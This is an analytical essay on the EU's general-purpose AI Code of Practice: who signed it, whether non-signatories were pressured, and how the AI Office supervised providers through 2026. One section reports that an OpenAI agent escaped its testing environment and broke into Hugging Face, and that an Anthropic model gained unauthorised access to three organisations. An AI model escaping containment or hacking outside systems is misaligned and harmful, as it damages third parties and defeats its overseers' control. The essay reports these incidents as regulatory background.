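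One would expect a company under threat to sign under protest, but people also sign contracts with clauses they dislike. Google's choice to accept a chapter it could have refused fits either explanation, since it may have feared the consequences of leaving a gap, or it may have had only mild objections and wanted good relations. xAI's choice is easier to interpret. It was willing to be a non-signatory for two of the three chapters, so it evidently did not think that avoiding the extra scrutiny was worth signing all three. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) offers a general explanation, that many companies signed "instead of risking non-compliance or reputational costs". That is a reasonable guess about their motives, though the companies did not say so.

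Meta refused to sign the Code on 18 July. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" in a statement quoted in Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). He said that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Meta had announced in February that it would not sign, months before the final text or the grace period existed, so its decision was not really a response to either.

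After Meta refused to sign, a Commission spokesperson told Politico that the Code was a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark", and that companies which complied by other means risked more regulatory scrutiny, as The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct* reports. Unlike the Q&A, the reported reply includes no reason for the extra scrutiny. Because it responded to one company's refusal, it also sounds more like a penalty for refusing than the same warning did in a general document. Of the Commission's public remarks that summer, this one comes closest to a threat. The word "benchmark" also suggests that the Commission meant to measure Meta's methods against a Code that Meta had rejected.

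Meta still refused to sign. On Nozick's account, a threat coerces only if it succeeds, so the Commission at most attempted to coerce Meta. But Meta's refusal is little evidence of how much pressure other companies faced. Meta is large enough to afford to design and defend its own compliance system, and the models it had released before August 2025 did not have to comply until 2027. Refusing would have been much more expensive for a start-up about to release its first model.

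OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta did not mention the grace period in their statements. The signatories' silence is weak evidence that they did not feel coerced, since few companies would announce that they had signed in order to be forgiven for breaking the law, and Google had asked about grace periods in June. The silence of Meta, which did not sign, is better evidence, because Meta had good reason to accuse the Commission publicly of bullying companies into a voluntary scheme but complained about the Code's content instead.

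## How signatories and non-signatories were treated, August 2025 to December 2026

### A year of talks

Bertuzzi pointed out in July 2025 that the Commission could start questioning non-signatories that September and have a case ready when its powers began. There is no public sign that it did. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Until then, the Office relied on informal questions and the technical compliance dialogues.

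The European Commission says these dialogues are meant to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. It does not limit them to signatories, but it says most of the relevant providers had signed the Code, so a typical dialogue was presumably with a signatory. Mätzler calls the supervision of that year "very cooperative". He bases this on his own firm's clients and does not say which of them had signed. If some had not, the AI Office was in practice giving non-signatories much of the patience it had promised only to signatories.

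The Commission also had a plan for the year that treated both groups alike. It would rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But the panel had only "recently held its first meeting" when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so it cannot have contributed much to supervision during the grace year.

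One difference was that only signatories had a place in the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most signatories have joined, that members may comment on guidance documents, and that the Taskforce may give updates on what the regulator expects. CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, where topics included "marginal-risk clauses". These cover cases where a developer might change its safety approach because competitors are releasing more capable and possibly unsafe models. The AI Office told members that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

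That was useful to hear two weeks before fines became possible. A non-signatory with a similar clause in its own safety policy could not attend the meeting and had to learn the AI Office's view some other way. This disadvantage is modest, because the Taskforce does not replace the AI Office's public consultations on guidance. It would matter more if the AI Office judged non-signatories by the interpretation of the Code that it works out with signatories.

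Meta is the best-known company to refuse the Code. Nothing made public up to early December 2026 indicates that the AI Office questioned Meta more than it questioned signatories, delayed one of its models, or penalised it under the AI Act. This evidence is limited, because the dialogues took place in private and extensive questioning would have left no public trace. The Commission did issue an interim order against Meta in 2026, but it was unrelated to the Code. Meta had banned AI assistants from WhatsApp and then introduced fees, and the Commission found a risk of irreparable harm to the market for such assistants, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

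### Who stayed on the list

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28, plus xAI for the Safety and Security chapter. By September its list had fallen to 21, again plus xAI. The best-known of these were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 were Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list.

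Eight names on the April list of signatories were gone: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta was new. The Commission has given no reason for the changes. Signatories may withdraw at any time, so the eight may have left by choice. But according to the Commission's FAQ, only providers of GPAI models and companies that might become providers can sign, and none of the eight is a well-known model developer. The Commission may therefore have removed firms that were ineligible. That seems a little more likely than eight separate withdrawals within a few months, though several small firms could have reconsidered at once as enforcement approached. The Commission was already showing the shorter list on 1 August, the day before its enforcement powers began.

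The broader version of the good-faith promise expired on 2 August 2026, and a company that had signed only for the leniency could have withdrawn that month. None of the well-known signatories had withdrawn by September, which suggests that the grace period was not the only thing keeping them in. But the Commission's warning to non-signatories had no end date, so we cannot tell whether the signatories stayed because they liked the Code or because they feared extra scrutiny.

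The Commission also slightly changed how it advertised the Code. In April its main page offered signatories less paperwork and more "legal certainty" than other methods would. By August the wording was "legal certainty and trust". The FAQ on signing had mentioned trust since 2025, so the policy was not new, but the Commission had now put it on the main page, next to the list of signatories.

Meta signed a different code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content. It covers the marking and labelling of such content, which the AI Act has required since 2 August 2026. Like the GPAI Code, it is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with a binding duty. The European Commission counted 266 signatories on 18 November 2026 and named Meta among the prominent AI companies that had joined the section for providers. Amazon, which had signed the GPAI Code in full, was not on the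 list.

Meta, then, does not refuse EU codes on principle, and the Commission willingly publicised its signature a year after the dispute over the GPAI Code. Both facts are slight evidence that Meta had not become an outcast in Brussels. The companies seem to have decided code by code, based on what each would require of them. That is easier to explain if the pressure to sign was mild, although a labelling code is also a much smaller commitment than one covering training data and catastrophic risks.

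### The first formal requests

The Commission's letters of 24 August, titled "Simple request for information", went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, a Commission spokesman told Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The word "simple" fits the procedure described in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August). If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine only after that.

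Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described two sets of questions in an interview with Euractiv. The Commission asked some makers of the most advanced models about security, including how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access these companies give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler confirms that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55.

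The other strand concerned copyright. Euractiv reports that this strand alone covered more than 30 companies, but the spokesman appears to have used that figure for all the requests. Virkkunen said that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-content summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. So on her account, the Commission chose the recipients because of these omissions, regardless of whether they had signed the code.

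The Commission did not publish the list of recipients. Counting xAI, only 22 companies had signed any part of the Code, so even if all of them received a letter, at least nine recipients were non-signatories. The true number was probably higher, since it is unlikely that every signatory had neglected its summaries or ignored informal questions.

This looks like the extra scrutiny that the Commission had warned of, but a rule that ignores signatures could produce the same result. Suppose that 20 signatories and 60 non-signatories supply models in the EU, and that 2 of the signatories and 30 of the non-signatories have published no summary. An official who writes to every company without a summary, without checking who has signed, will send 30 of the 32 letters to non-signatories. Showing that refusing the Code itself attracted questions would require comparing whether letters went to two companies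 with the same record on summaries and informal questions, only one of which had signed. Nobody outside the Commission can make that comparison without the list of companies that received letters.

The criteria were also fair, because every provider must publish the summary and the Commission has few other ways to deal with a company that does not reply to informal questions. A company that sells only models from before August 2025 may have published nothing and still be within the law, because its deadline is a year away. But a request for information is a reasonable way to find that out, and is much milder than a fine.

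Virkkunen's explanation of why the request left out some providers is more awkward for the Commission. She told Euractiv that the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them over the preceding months. She seems to have meant the makers of advanced models. Non-signatories could also have had such a dialogue, but it was easier for signatories, because those that signed the Safety and Security chapter send the AI Office regular reports and most signatories meet it in the Taskforce. Signing the Code may therefore have spared some companies a formal request without anyone intending to reward them for it. The Commission had predicted roughly this in its 2025 warning to non-signatories.

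Mätzler reads the requests as showing that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code by now or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act, though, lets a non-signatory use measures that match none of the Code's chapters. If the AI Office put it the way Mätzler does, it was holding non-signatories to a code they had declined to sign. But the phrase is a lawyer's summary and could easily be shorthand for complying with the Act on the three subjects that the chapters cover.

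### Two signatories under investigation

The Commission named no recipients for six weeks. Then Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed the whole Code. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that she said several Chinese firms had also received binding requests, but she did not name them. No recipient can be identified as a non-signatory, but the Chinese firms come closest, since none of China's leading developers has signed. It is unclear whether the Commission asked them about security or copyright.

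On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. During tests that summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. Citing the same report, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) states that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It is not clear whether these requests were part of the August batch or came later.

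The case shows that signing did not give companies immunity once the grace period was over. It also qualifies Virkkunen's remark in August. Talking to the AI Office may spare a company a formal request, but apparently only while the AI Office is satisfied with the answers.

The Commission's legal position was disputed because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, said it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as in service because it had escaped during development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him from the Euronews report, along with an unnamed Commission official who replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as the example. The same argument applies to the Anthropic incident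 only if that incident also had effects in the EU. Whoever is right, the Commission applied its most debatable interpretation of its new powers to two signatories, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it reserved its hostility for those who refused to sign.

Meta, which did not sign the code, would make a good comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI, which did. Borak lists all three among the companies whose models had been involved in recent hacking incidents. If the AI Office sent Meta no request about this, it treated a non-signatory more leniently than two signatories. A request with twice as many questions as the signatories received would support the critics. Whether the AI Office sent Meta a request, and what it asked, is not public. When Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied immediately.

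### What the AI Office could manage

Staffing limited how much scrutiny any company could receive. In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 employees, with just over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a reply by Virkkunen to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. These 40 or so people had to follow the world's most advanced models, read the signatories' reports, and investigate incidents like the one at Hugging Face. They could hardly have run a campaign against every non-signatory as well. Checking whether a company has published a summary and sending it a standard letter takes much less work, which may be one reason the copyright strand reached so many companies.

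The limits were also partly legal, since the procedural rules for evaluating models and imposing fines took effect only on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. By then the AI Office had appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as Lead Scientific Adviser, apparently the post it had been unable to fill a year earlier. It had also opened channels for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission. A complaint through these channels can bring a signatory to the AI Office's attention as easily as a non-signatory.

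Most politicians who commented on enforcement that autumn wanted more of it. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In late November, civil-society groups were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any fine against a GPAI provider or any compulsory evaluation of a model, and it had not named any non-signatory as the target of a request. It had therefore never applied the part of the Act that could most clearly favour signatories, which requires it to take code commitments into account when it sets a fine. It had also not said publicly whether it would accept any non-signatory's alternative means of compliance as adequate.
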